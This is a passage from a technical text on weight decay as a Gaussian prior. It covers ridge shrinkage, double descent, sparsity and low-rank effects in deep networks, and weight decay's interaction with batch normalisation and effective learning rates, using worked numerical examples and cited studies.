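This is the ridge estimate of Hoerl and Kennard. Its effect is easiest to see along the eigenvectors of XᵀX, which are perpendicular directions in weight space. The eigenvalue s of a direction is the sum of the squared training inputs along it. The least-squares estimate of w along that direction has a standard error of σ/√s, so the data determine that part of w well when the inputs vary a lot in that direction and s is large.

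Let â be the least-squares estimate of the weight along one such direction. Moving to another value a raises the sum of squared errors by s(a − â)², and the penalty contributes κa². Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

a = â × s/(s + κ)

The prior multiplies the least-squares estimate â along each direction by s/(s + κ), where κ = σ²/τ². The result is an average of â and the prior mean, zero, weighted by how precisely the data and the prior each determine a. The estimate barely changes if s is much larger than κ, and it halves if s equals κ. When there are more weights than examples, s is zero along some directions. Least squares leaves a undetermined along these directions, and the prior sets it to zero. As κ approaches zero, the ridge estimate therefore approaches the least-squares solution with the smallest norm.

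For example, two standardised inputs might have a correlation of 0.99 across 100 examples. The eigenvalues are then 199, for raising both weights together, and 1, for raising one weight while lowering the other. If both true weights are 1, noise might lead least squares to estimate them as 2 and 0, which gets their sum right but their difference wrong. With σ = τ = 1, the prior multiplies the sum by 0.995 and the difference by 0.5, giving weights of about 1.5 and 0.5. This halves the error in the difference and barely changes the sum, which the data already determine well.

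### Biases and intercepts

A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum of inputs. In a linear model it is called the intercept, and Hastie notes that statisticians typically leave it out of the penalty. Penalising it would make predictions depend on where the measurement scale has its zero. Suppose a model predicts temperature from centred inputs, with 100 examples and κ = 25. The intercept's direction has s = 100, so the penalty would multiply the intercept by 0.8. If the temperatures average 20 °C, predictions would be 4 degrees too low on average. In kelvin, the same temperatures average 293, so predictions would be about 59 degrees too low.

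A similar argument applies less exactly to deep networks. Biases set the level at which each unit operates, while the weights determine how strongly it responds to its inputs. There are also far fewer biases than weights; a layer connecting 512 units to 512 others has 512 biases and 262,144 weights. Practice varies, but Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, describe the common choice in Bayesian work as a prior, often Gaussian, over both weights and biases.

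Leaving the biases out of the penalty is equivalent to giving them a flat prior, so they can still have the problems of maximum likelihood. For example, if every training label belongs to the same class, an unpenalised output bias can grow without limit.

### Effective parameters, bias and variance

Adding up the shrinkage factors over all directions gives the effective number of parameters:

Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + σ²/τ²)

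Without a penalty, each direction that the data determine at all counts as one effective parameter. With a penalty, well-determined directions still count as almost one each, but poorly determined ones count as much less. The model with two nearly identical inputs has 0.995 + 0.5, or about 1.5, effective parameters. This number is a better measure of how much noise a linear model can fit than the raw count of weights, because it reflects both the data and the prior.

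Shrinkage reduces the noise in the estimate, but it also introduces a bias toward zero. If the true weight along a direction is c, the expected squared error of the MAP estimate is

(κ/(s + κ))² c² + σ²s/(s + κ)²

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Least squares has no bias and a variance of σ²/s. Along the poorly determined direction of the example, where s = κ = σ = 1, the variance falls from 1 to 0.25 and the squared bias is c²/4. Comparing the two errors for any values of s, σ and τ shows that MAP does better exactly when

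c² < 2τ² + σ²/s

The prior can therefore be fairly inaccurate and still reduce the expected error, especially where the data are weak. It increases the error when the true weight is well outside the range that is likely under the prior. The expected error is smallest when τ² = c².

In Hastie's simulation with 100 examples and 54 inputs, the least-squares coefficients were unbiased but varied widely, while those from a well-chosen penalty were much closer to the true values and predicted better. But the penalty adds little bias only if it is well chosen.

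If the true weights come from the Gaussian prior and the noise is Gaussian, ridge with κ = σ²/τ² has the lowest expected squared error of any estimator. The posterior is also Gaussian, so its peak is its mean. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) recalls this result and examines the case where the true weights are fixed and need not resemble draws from the prior. It considers every rule that shrinks each direction by a continuous function of its eigenvalue, in the limit of many weights and examples. Even with the best κ, ridge can match the best such rule only if the true weights are, on average, equally large along the directions where inputs vary a lot and those where they vary little.

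Tuning a single τ shared by all weights can only choose among shrinkage curves of the form s/(s + κ), and for some problems the best curve has another shape.

### A classifier with two training examples

The prior has a more drastic effect on separable classification, because it gives the weights a finite best value. Two training examples are enough to show how. Let one have x = 1 and label +1, and the other x = −1 and label −1, with a single weight w. The likelihood is

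p(D | w) = 1/(1 + e^−w)²

It rises towards 1 as w grows and has no maximum. With a Gaussian prior, MAP instead minimises

2 log(1 + e^−w) + w²/(2τ²)

For large w, the first term can fall only a little further while the second keeps growing, so the minimum occurs at a finite w. Setting the derivative to zero gives w(1 + e^w) = 2τ², which has exactly one solution for each τ.

| τ | MAP weight | Confidence in the training labels |
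|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 7.84 | 0.9996 |

The data are the same in each row. Two correctly labelled points cannot determine whether the right confidence is 66% or 98%, so the prior determines the fitted confidence. A much wider prior still gives a finite weight, because the weight grows only roughly in proportion to the logarithm of τ, but a finite weight does not guarantee a sensible probability.

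With N examples of the same kind, the condition becomes w(1 + e^w) = Nτ², so 200 examples with τ = 1 give the same weight as two examples with τ = 10. As Nτ² increases, the prior has less influence and the weight slowly grows without limit, as it does under maximum likelihood. This growth is reasonable if the labels are always right.

It is less reasonable when they are not. In the earlier problem, noise flips 5% of labels, but a training set of 20 happens to contain none of the flipped ones. The best weight for new data is 2.94. MAP gives 2.13 with τ = 1, for an expected test loss of 0.219, and 5.83 with τ = 10, for a loss of 0.295. The lowest possible loss is 0.199. A prior with τ ≈ 1.7 would give the best weight, but the 20 training examples give no evidence for that value. As before, the choice of τ changes only the confidence of the predictions, not their accuracy.

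### Tuned penalties and double descent

Ridge regression divides by s + κ, which is never smaller than κ, so it avoids the near-zero division that causes the double descent peak. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) asked in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* whether the best penalty removes the peak altogether.

Their main theorem covers linear regression with independent standard Gaussian inputs, a true linear relationship, and Gaussian noise of constant variance. If κ is chosen to minimize expected test error at each training set size, adding examples never raises that expected error. The result holds for any number of weights, training set size and true weight vector, without averaging over a prior.

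The best penalty in this setting is

κ = dσ²/‖β‖²

where d is the number of weights and β is the true weight vector. This is σ²/τ² for a prior whose variance equals the mean squared true weight, ‖β‖²/d. The best penalty is thus the Gaussian prior with the right scale, and it stays the same as the training set grows. With this penalty, the expected test error is the noise variance σ² plus the average of Σⱼ σ²/(sⱼ + κ) over training sets. A new example can raise the eigenvalues of XᵀX but cannot lower them, so every term in the sum either falls or stays the same.

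The table shows how large the effect can be, using an example with 100 weights whose mean squared true value is 0.04 and noise of variance 1, so that τ = 0.2 and κ = 25. It gives the expected test error in excess of the noise. The values for the tuned fit use the standard approximation for large random matrices.

| Training examples | Excess error, no penalty | Excess error, κ = 25 | Effective parameters, κ = 25 |
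|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 36 |
| 90 | 10.4 | 1.7 | 57 |
| 98 | 98 | 1.6 | 60 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 65 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 97 |

The penalty cuts the excess error by a factor of about 60 at 98 examples but makes almost no difference at 1,000. The effective number of parameters rises steadily with the number of examples but always stays below it, so the fit never has to pass exactly through every noisy target.

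Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that any penalty stronger than the best one removes the peak in test error that can appear as examples are added. A prior that is too narrow may therefore raise the test error, but it doesn't make extra data harmful. Another theorem covers models that project the inputs onto a random subspace of d dimensions and fit a ridge regression there. With the best penalty for each d, increasing d never raises the average test error.

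These results depend on their assumptions, as a counterexample by Nakkiran and colleagues shows. It has two inputs, and only one is non-zero in any example. The first occurs 98% of the time and always has target 1. The second occurs 2% of the time and has target +20 or −20 at random. Going from one training example to two raises the expected test error of the best ridge fit from below 8.157 to above 8.179. The noisy input needs a strong penalty and the clean one a weak penalty, but the same κ applies to both.

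For Gaussian inputs with unequal variances and correlations, they conjectured that the tuned error still never rises with more data. Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, proved this in the limit where the numbers of weights and examples grow in a fixed ratio. The proof does not require Gaussian inputs or a truly linear relationship, but it assumes a constant signal-to-noise ratio. It uses the fact that averaging many unpenalised fits, each to a random subset of the examples, has the same effect as a ridge penalty on the full data. The error of the best such average is easier to analyse, and it never rises with more data. The original conjecture covers every finite training set, which this proof does not.

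*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) extends the result to test data from a different distribution than the training data. In its experiment on MNIST digits with several kinds of distribution shift, the error of the tuned fit fell steadily as the training set grew from 25 to 200 images. A badly tuned penalty generally does not guarantee that error falls as training data are added.

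The model-size theorem may be more fragile than the one about data. Hastie fitted smooth curves to 100 examples with nine inputs and increased the number of parameters from 10 to 271. The unpenalised test error rose to around 2,000 near the point of interpolation. With tuned ridge, the error was fairly flat but lowest at about 20 parameters. The penalty removed the peak but did not make the largest model the best, because the features Hastie added were not random projections of the kind in the theorem.

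Nakkiran and colleagues then tested models closer to deep networks. The first was a two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer, trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes. With too little regularisation, the test error peaked both as they added training examples and as they added hidden units. The best L2 penalty removed both peaks. Only the second layer learned from the data, so this was still ridge regression on random features.

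For fully trained networks, they used five-layer convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained each network for a million steps with different amounts of weight decay, using the true labels and standard random flips and crops. Networks with little or no weight decay showed double descent. With the best weight decay for each width, test error fell mostly steadily as the networks grew.

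This is good evidence that the peak in these networks comes from too little regularisation and is not an unavoidable effect of their size. However, the experiments covered only one family of networks and one data set. No single λ was best at every width, so avoiding the peak this way would require tuning the penalty again for each model size. Nakkiran and colleagues also left open why large networks in practice often improve steadily with more data even without careful tuning of the penalty.

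## What the penalty favours in deep networks

In linear regression, a Gaussian prior shrinks the fit along every direction but does not remove any direction that the data determine. Because a deep network multiplies the weights of successive layers together, the same penalty can switch off whole units, reduce the rank of the learned map or hold the entire network at zero.

### A chain of scalar weights

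The simplest deep model is a chain of L layers with one weight each and no non-linear functions. For an input of 1, its output is the product c = w₁w₂…w_L. If the target is y and the noise has variance 1, the penalised loss is, apart from a constant,

½(y − c)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + … + w_L²)

A chain of any length can produce any value of c, so adding layers changes only the penalty on each value, not what the model can represent.

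With one layer, c is the weight itself, and setting the derivative to zero gives c = y/(1 + λ). This is the proportional shrinkage of ridge regression.

With two layers, many pairs of weights a and b give the same product. The pairs (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1) all give c = 1, but their squares add up to 2, 4.25 and 100.01. The cheapest pair follows from the identity

(a² + b²)/2 = |ab| + (|a| − |b|)²/2

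The last term is zero when the two weights have the same size, so the smallest penalty for a product c is λ|c|. This is the lasso penalty, although the prior on each weight is Gaussian. For positive y, the best product is c = max(y − λ, 0), a rule known as soft thresholding.

With three layers, the cheapest weights each have size |c|^(1/3), and the least penalty is (3λ/2)|c|^(2/3). A non-zero solution for positive y must satisfy c + λc^(−1/3) = y, and its loss must also be lower than ½y², the loss at c = 0. For λ = 0.2 the results are:

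| Layers | Least penalty for product c | Best c for y = 1 | Best c for y = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1c² | 0.833 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.2\|c\| | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3\|c\|^(2/3) | 0.78 | 0 |

The three chains give similar estimates when the target is large, but only the one-layer chain gives a nonzero estimate when the target is small. The difference comes from the slope of the penalty near c = 0, as it does between ridge and the lasso. With three layers, this slope becomes infinite as c approaches 0.

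Kamber and Parhi solved this problem for every depth. With three or more layers, the best product is zero until |y| reaches a threshold, and then it jumps. In the notation used here, the threshold is

((L − 1)/(L − 2)) × (λ(L − 2))^(L/(2L − 2))

For λ = 0.2 and three layers, the threshold is about 0.60. When y reaches it, the best product jumps from zero to about 0.30. The threshold rises to 0.81 with four layers, 0.97 with five and 1.09 with six, so a six-layer chain with the same λ would give zero even for y = 1. The same prior variance is thus a much stronger assumption in a longer chain.

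Thresholding helps if the small targets are noise. But if y = 0.1 is a real effect, the deeper chains shrink it to zero, while the one-layer model keeps five sixths of it.

### A local minimum at zero

In a chain of three or more layers, zero is a local minimum of the penalised loss for every target and every positive λ. If all three weights in a three-layer chain are 0.01 and y = 1, their product is 0.000001, which lowers the squared-error term by about 0.000001 compared with zero weights. The penalty is 0.00003, which is 30 times as large. This ratio grows as the weights shrink, so every small step away from zero raises the penalised loss.

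The result therefore depends on the starting weights. With y = 1, λ = 0.2 and three equal positive weights, gradient descent with small steps shrinks the weights to zero if they start below about 0.202. If they start above that value, they converge to 0.92. The penalised loss is 0.5 at zero and 0.28 at 0.92, so starting slightly below the threshold gives a much worse result.

A two-layer network has no such trap. When y is larger than λ, zero is a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, and equal positive weights grow away from zero however small they start. When y is at most λ, zero is the best solution anyway.

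### Sparse preferences over ReLU units

Many deep networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU with inputs x, incoming weights w and bias b outputs max(0, w·x + b). Multiplying w and b by a positive number γ and dividing the unit's outgoing weights v by γ leaves the network's function unchanged. Arbitrarily large weights can therefore produce the same function.

Among these versions, the penalty is smallest when the unit's incoming weights w and outgoing weights v have equal length. By the same identity as in the two-layer chain, the minimum of (‖w‖² + ‖v‖²)/2 is then ‖w‖‖v‖. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, call this the neural balance theorem. The lengths are equal for every such unit in a network that minimises the penalised loss, provided the penalty leaves out the biases. They date an early version of the sparsity result that follows from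 the theorem to 1998, and its rediscovery to 2015.

Even a very weak penalty makes this selection. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) examines networks with one hidden layer, for loss functions that have a minimum. As λ goes to zero, the penalised solutions stay bounded, and any limit they approach represents its function with the smallest possible weights.

For a network with one hidden layer, the total penalty is now λ times the sum of ‖w‖‖v‖ over the units. Rescaling every incoming vector to length one turns this into λ times the sum of the outgoing lengths, a penalty statisticians call the group lasso. Because the lengths are not squared, this penalty can set all of a unit's outgoing weights to zero at once. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) calls this effect the "secret sparsity of weight decay".

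A short calculation shows when a unit is worth keeping. Suppose that a network has one output and a squared-error loss of (1/2N)Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))². Consider adding a unit with incoming direction u and a small outgoing weight a. The loss changes at the rate

−(1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) max(0, uᵀxᵢ)

per unit of a, while the penalty rises at the rate λ|a|/a, which has size λ. Adding the unit lowers the penalised loss only if the first rate is larger in size than λ. In other words, the unit's output must be sufficiently correlated with the errors that the rest of the network makes. This is the same comparison as that between y and λ in the two-layer chain.

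The penalty favours few distinct features, but not necessarily few units. One unit with ‖w‖ = ‖v‖ = 1 has a penalty of 1. Two copies of it, each with incoming and outgoing weight vectors scaled to length √½, together produce the same function and also have a total penalty of 1. A trained network may therefore have more active units than distinct features.

Gradient descent shrinks useless units only gradually, so an ordinary training run can end with many weak units that the exact minimum of the penalised loss would not contain.

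### From path norms to functions

The sum of ‖w‖‖v‖ over the hidden units is one form of the path norm. Networks that represent the same function can have different path norms, so the useful quantity is the smallest path norm among them. For networks with one hidden layer and one output, *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) states that this minimum equals the variation norm. That norm measures the total weight needed to build a function from ReLU units, without fixing the number of units in advance.

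With a single input variable, the graph of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network is made of straight pieces, and each unit can change the slope at one point. Parhi and Nowak show that the variation norm then equals the sum of the absolute changes in slope, provided the units bend the graph at different points. A change in slope from 0 to 2 adds 2 to the norm whether it happens at one corner or over ten smaller ones.

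Classical smoothing splines penalise the squared second derivative instead, which spreads the bending out and gives any sharp corner an infinite penalty, whereas the neural network penalty allows corners. If the network also has an unpenalised straight-line term and enough units, at least one solution that minimises the penalised loss uses fewer units than there are training examples, though others may use more.

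*PathProx* (2022) points out that the penalty on a unit, ‖w‖‖v‖, also bounds how quickly the unit's contribution can change with its input, so stronger decay favours units that are less sensitive on average. A function with one sharp but useful change still needs a large penalty somewhere.

*Sampling Theory for Super-Resolution with Implicit Neural Representations* (Najaf and Ongie, 2025) uses this sparsity to recover images. The network maps a position in an image to its brightness, and the data are low-frequency measurements of the image, which leave out much of its fine detail. Najaf and Ongie proved that if a single unit can represent the true image, that image is the unique solution under a modified form of weight decay, given enough measurements. Under stricter assumptions, the result extends to images that need several units. Their experiments on such images agreed with the theory,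 and deeper networks were better at recovering images made of flat regions.

The prior matches the problem well because the test images are simple in terms of the units the network uses. This doesn't mean that sparse units suit every data set.

In networks with more hidden layers, the outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next, so the penalties on different layers interact. Parhi and Nowak still obtain a penalty with unsquared products of lengths, and they expect it to give sparse solutions. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) studies another measure of deep networks, which groups weights differently and limits the sum of absolute weights entering each unit. This encourages each unit to have few inputs but does not necessarily remove whole units.

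### Why deeper networks are cheap to scale and expensive to average

*Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) defines the cost of a function as the smallest penalty among all the weights that produce it. For a ReLU network with L layers of weights, multiplying a function by a positive constant k multiplies this cost by k^(2/L). Making the outputs eight times larger therefore multiplies the cost by 8 with two layers and by 4 with three. With three layers, doubling the weights in every layer multiplies the outputs by eight and the penalty by four.

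Ongie and Parhi proved that, with more than two layers, the average of two functions can have a higher penalty than either function alone. Their proof requires at least two input dimensions, at least two output dimensions, and a set of inputs that fills some region of space. This cannot happen with a norm, so no norm on functions fully describes what weight decay favours in these networks.

A linear network with L layers computes the product of its weight matrices, M = W_L…W₁. The singular values of M are the factors by which it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. If the hidden layers are wide enough, the smallest total penalty on weights that produce M is (Lλ/2) times the sum of its singular values, each raised to the power 2/L.

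Take one matrix that passes on only the first of two inputs and another that passes on only the second. Each has singular values 1 and 0, while their average has ½ and ½. The sums in the penalty are:

| Layers | Either matrix alone | Their average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.26 |

With a single layer, spreading a given total stretch over two directions gives a smaller penalty than concentrating it in one. With three layers the reverse is true, and this causes the low-rank bias.

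### Fitting a matrix with several layers

Kamber and Parhi worked out the consequence for a linear network that must reproduce a target matrix under squared error. The best product has the same singular vectors as the target, which means that it stretches along the same directions. The problem then separates into one scalar chain for each singular value. For a target with singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and with ½ of the squared error and λ = 0.2, the solutions are:

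| Layers | Singular values of the best product | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83, 0.42, 0.08 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.30, 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.78, 0, 0 | 1 |

The three-layer solution drops the second singular value because 0.5 is below the threshold of 0.60. The best product is unique unless the target has a singular value exactly at the threshold. Many sets of layer weights produce that product.

These calculations apply directly to a linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Correlated inputs would change how strongly the likelihood counteracts the penalty in each direction. Non-linear units depart further from these assumptions. A ReLU network is linear within any region of input space where the same units are active, which is a reason to study the linear case. But the regions share weights, and the network as a whole doesn't separate into scalar chains.

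The same mathematics can produce sparsity among individual weights. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization*, consider replacing each weight with a product of K factors and applying weight decay to the factors. When K is greater than two, the minima match those of a penalty on the original weight's absolute value raised to the power 2/K. Ordinary networks don't factor every weight this way, so weight decay does not generally set their individual weights to zero.

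Finding these sparse solutions can be hard. In an example by Xu and colleagues, the target is 1 and the model is y^K, with K odd and all the factors tied to the same value y. Without a penalty, gradient descent from y = −1 with a step size below ¼ never reaches positive values, because the gradient contains the factor y^(K−1) and almost vanishes as y approaches zero. Their method rescales the learning rate for each weight to avoid this. On the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it gave much sparser residual networks than an absolute-value penalty at similar accuracy. But the rescaling also changes the effective penalty, so the results don't isolate the effect of an ordinary Gaussian prior.

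### Rank in trained networks

The linear theory predicts lower rank under stronger decay, and Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tested whether this happens in practical models. The experiments covered four kinds of network:

- VGG, a convolutional network, classifying CIFAR-10 images
- a UNet, which combines coarse and fine image features, generating handwritten digits
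- an LSTM, which processes a sequence step by step, recognising speech
- a Transformer, the standard design for language models, predicting text from Wikipedia

Yunis measured effective rank, which is low when a few singular values make up most of the sum of all the singular values. Increasing weight decay lowered the effective rank in all four networks. The decay coefficients ranged from 0 to 0.1 for VGG and from 0 to 10 for the others. Moderate decay could improve predictions, but at the highest settings the weights collapsed towards zero. The level at which decay became excessive depended on the network and the task.

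In a separate test, Yunis removed the smaller half of the singular values from every weight matrix except the last. Without further training, the networks performed almost as well as before. Removing the larger half reduced performance much more. The low effective rank therefore reflects how the networks compute their outputs, as well as the sizes of their weights.

This is fairly broad evidence for a low-rank effect, but it doesn't confirm the mechanism in the linear theory. That theory requires the singular vectors of neighbouring layers to align, and Yunis found only weak alignment in most cases. Every network except VGG also used AdamW, an optimiser whose decay step is not exactly an L2 penalty. Lower rank isn't always better, either. Yunis suggests that a language model may need many directions to memorise rare words, while a classifier with ten classes may need few.

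### Collapse under strong decay

When λ is large enough, the best deep linear network outputs zero for every input. For a target whose largest singular value is 1, this happens above λ = 1 with two layers, about 0.40 with three and about 0.17 with six. It never happens with one layer, where increasing λ only shrinks the fit. Kamber and Parhi trained networks with three and four layers on random matrices and found the predicted collapse after 5,000 steps. They tuned the training settings extensively at each penalty strength, because the problem also has bad local minima.

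*A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) classifies every point where the gradient is zero. With two layers, every such point is either a global minimum or a saddle point from which the loss can fall. With three or more, there can be several local minima. If a target has two different singular values, both well above their thresholds, one local minimum keeps both, another keeps only the larger and a third keeps neither. The point that keeps only the smaller is a saddle point. For almost all penalty strengths, gradient descent from random weights reaches a local minimum, but not necessarily the best one.

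The earlier paper *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) found the same trap at zero when training on general inputs with a single numerical target. With one hidden layer, zero is a saddle point if the average product of input and target is large enough compared with the penalty, and the global minimum otherwise. With two or more hidden layers, zero is always a local minimum, and it is harder to avoid when the signal is weak.

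Ziyin and colleagues also trained non-linear networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. On tasks with a weak linear signal, networks with standard random starting weights stayed at the zero solution, even when linear regression could do better. When they increased the weight decay on CIFAR-10, the performance of a ResNet18 (an 18-layer image network with skip connections) fell to that of a trivial classifier, but a linear model's did not.

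The image result resembles the predicted collapse, but a practical ResNet differs from the theory. Skip connections let a signal bypass some layers even when their weights are zero, and normalisation can make the size of the weights before it irrelevant to the output. In practice, if a deep network under strong decay gives constant predictions, the cause may be a penalty that makes zero the best solution or starting weights from which training cannot escape zero. Lowering λ addresses the first problem, while larger starting weights may be enough for the second.

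### Functions drawn from the prior

So far, the prior has appeared as a penalty on weights that fit the data. It can also generate functions before there are any data: draw every weight from its Gaussian and see what the network computes. In the scalar chain, with τ = 1, the product has mean zero and variance 1 at every depth, but its distribution changes a lot:

| Layers | Chance that \|c\| is below 0.1 | Chance that \|c\| is above 5 |
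|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.00006% |
| 2 | 22% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 36% | 0.6% |

Deeper chains give more products close to zero and more very large ones. One small factor is enough to make a product small, while several moderately large factors can make it very large.

Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, proved a similar result for finite-width networks with units such as ReLUs. For a fixed input, the weighted sum entering a unit in the first hidden layer is Gaussian. In layer ℓ, the probability that this sum exceeds x falls roughly like exp(−x^(2/ℓ)), ignoring constants. The second layer thus has exponential tails, and deeper layers have heavier ones. Tails do not get heavier with depth in this way when units have bounded outputs, as sigmoids do.

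The exponent 2/ℓ matches the one in the chain's penalty because the most likely way to get a very large product is for all the factors to be equally large, which is also the arrangement with the smallest sum of squares. A large function is therefore less improbable in a deep network than in a shallow one with the same Gaussian prior.

Vladimirova and colleagues recount that Neal proved in 1996 that a network with one hidden layer and random Gaussian weights approaches a Gaussian process as its width grows, provided the variance of the output weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the width. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Later researchers extended the result to deeper and convolutional networks.

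The heavy tails and the Gaussian limit are compatible. When a second-layer unit is fed by H ReLU units, its weighted sum is Gaussian for fixed first-layer outputs, but the variance depends on those outputs. The relative spread of this variance is √(5/H), which is 50% for 20 units and 5% for 2,000. As H grows, the variance becomes nearly constant and the distribution becomes nearly Gaussian, but at any finite width its tails are still heavier than a Gaussian's.

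For infinitely wide ReLU networks without biases, the prior also determines how similar the outputs are at different inputs. With one hidden layer and an angle θ between two inputs, the correlation between their outputs is

[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π

For perpendicular inputs, the correlation is 0.32 with one hidden layer. Applying the same formula to the angle implied by the previous correlation gives 0.49 with two hidden layers and 0.60 with three. Added depth therefore makes random functions vary less with the direction of the input, relative to their overall size.

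That overall size depends strongly on the prior variance. On average, each layer fed by H ReLU units multiplies the signal's variance by Hτ²/2. With τ = 0.2, as in the earlier example, a layer fed by 512 units multiplies the variance by about 10, and ten such layers make typical outputs about 100,000 times larger. With τ = 0.045, which the same λ of 0.0005 gives for a million examples, the ten layers make typical outputs about 28 times smaller.

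The prior implied by a standard weight decay setting can favour implausible random functions, unlike a prior with τ² = 2/H. Its density in weight space is still highest at w = 0, where the network outputs zero for every input.

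## Normalisation layers and adaptive optimisers

Weight decay works as a Gaussian prior only if shrinking the weights changes what the network computes and training follows the gradient of the penalised loss. The first condition does not hold for many weights in networks with normalisation layers, and the second does not hold under AdamW, an optimiser widely used to train language models. Weight decay still affects the trained network in both cases, largely by controlling how much the weights change direction at each step.

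### Weights whose size does not matter

Batch normalisation acts on the weighted sum a = w·x that enters a unit. It subtracts the mean of a over the minibatch, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies the result by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. If w becomes ten times larger, so do a, its mean and its standard deviation, and the factor of ten cancels. The weights before the normalisation are therefore scale-invariant, which means that L(cw) = L(w) for every positive c. (Software adds a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is very slightly inexact.)

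With the L2 penalty, the loss at cw is

L(w) + (λ/2)c²‖w‖²

Reducing c lowers the second term and leaves the first unchanged. No non-zero w can be a minimum, because w/2 always has a lower penalised loss, and the normalised output is undefined at w = 0, so these weights have no MAP estimate. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that the penalty has no regularising effect on these weights, since it makes them smaller without making the function simpler.

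The prior variance also has no effect in a full Bayesian treatment if only the direction of the weights affects the output. A draw from a zero-mean Gaussian with the same variance for every weight points in a uniformly random direction, whatever the value of τ. Priors with τ = 0.01 and τ = 10 therefore give exactly the same distribution over functions.

### The effective learning rate

The size of scale-invariant weights does not affect the output, but it does affect training. The loss is constant along the line from the origin through w, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) with respect to w gives ∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c, so halving the weights doubles the gradient.

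Now write w = ru, where r is the length ‖w‖ and u is a vector of length one. A gradient step gives

w − η∇L(w) = r[u − (η/r²)∇L(u)]

The direction u = w/‖w‖ changes with an effective learning rate of η/‖w‖², so halving the weights quadruples the rate. Weight decay shrinks the weights and therefore makes the network change faster.

Because the gradient is perpendicular to w, every gradient step lengthens w, by Pythagoras' theorem. Decay shortens it. If G is the length of ∇L(u), one step changes the squared length to

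r²(new) = (1 − ηλ)²r² + η²G²/r²

The two effects balance, for small ηλ, when r⁴ = ηG²/(2λ). The effective learning rate is then √(2ηλ)/G, and w turns by an angle of about √(2ηλ) at each step. With η = 0.1 and G = 1, the balance depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Length of w | Effective learning rate | Turn per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.16 | 0.01 | 0.57° |
| 0.002 | 2.24 | 0.02 | 1.15° |
| 0.008 | 1.58 | 0.04 | 2.29° |

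Larger gradients would make w longer at equilibrium, but the angle would stay the same.

The difference between r⁴ and its final value shrinks by a factor of e about every 1/(4ηλ) steps. In the first row, that is 5,000 steps, or ten epochs of 500 steps each. Without weight decay, r⁴ keeps growing by about 2η²G² per step and the effective learning rate falls like 1/√t. After 50,000 steps with G = 1, the effective learning rate would be about 0.003, less than a third of the value in the first row.

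The equilibrium depends on η and λ only through their product, so the best learning rate should be inversely proportional to λ. Van Laarhoven found this relationship by cross-validation with a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. (The paper prints the equilibrium rate as √(η/λ), but its formulas give √(ηλ), up to constants.) When he rescaled the weights to length one after every update, λ had almost no influence on the test error unless λ was very large.

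### A test that isolates the effective learning rate

Weight decay reliably improves accuracy, even though shrinking normalised weights does not change the function they represent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) investigated why in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*. They trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 with minibatch gradient descent, and weight decay raised its test accuracy from 73.6% to 77.7%.

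Every layer except the last used batch normalisation, so the penalty could constrain the function in the classical way only in the last layer. Most of the gain came from applying weight decay to the other layers, where the penalty should be meaningless, while applying it to the last layer alone made almost no difference.

They then trained a network without weight decay and, after each epoch, rescaled the weights of each normalised layer to the length they had at the same epoch in a run with decay. This rescaling leaves the predictions unchanged but gives the network the same effective learning rates as the run with decay. It removed almost all of the difference in accuracy between the two runs, and adding decay to the last layer removed the rest.

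This is strong evidence that decay helps such networks mainly through the effective learning rate, but weaker evidence about why a higher rate helps. Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to larger gradient noise, which earlier work had found to act as a regulariser. However, the rescaling experiment does not separate the effect of noise from other effects of taking larger steps.

Their other two mechanisms involve K-FAC, an optimiser that multiplies the gradient by the inverse of an approximate curvature matrix. In a linear network, decay under one version of K-FAC is equivalent to penalising how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. Decay does constrain the function in this case, but the penalty differs from the Gaussian one. The other mechanism involves damping, a constant that K-FAC adds to the curvature matrix. As the weights grow, the curvature shrinks and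 the constant dominates, so K-FAC starts to behave like ordinary gradient descent. Decay prevents this by keeping the weights small.

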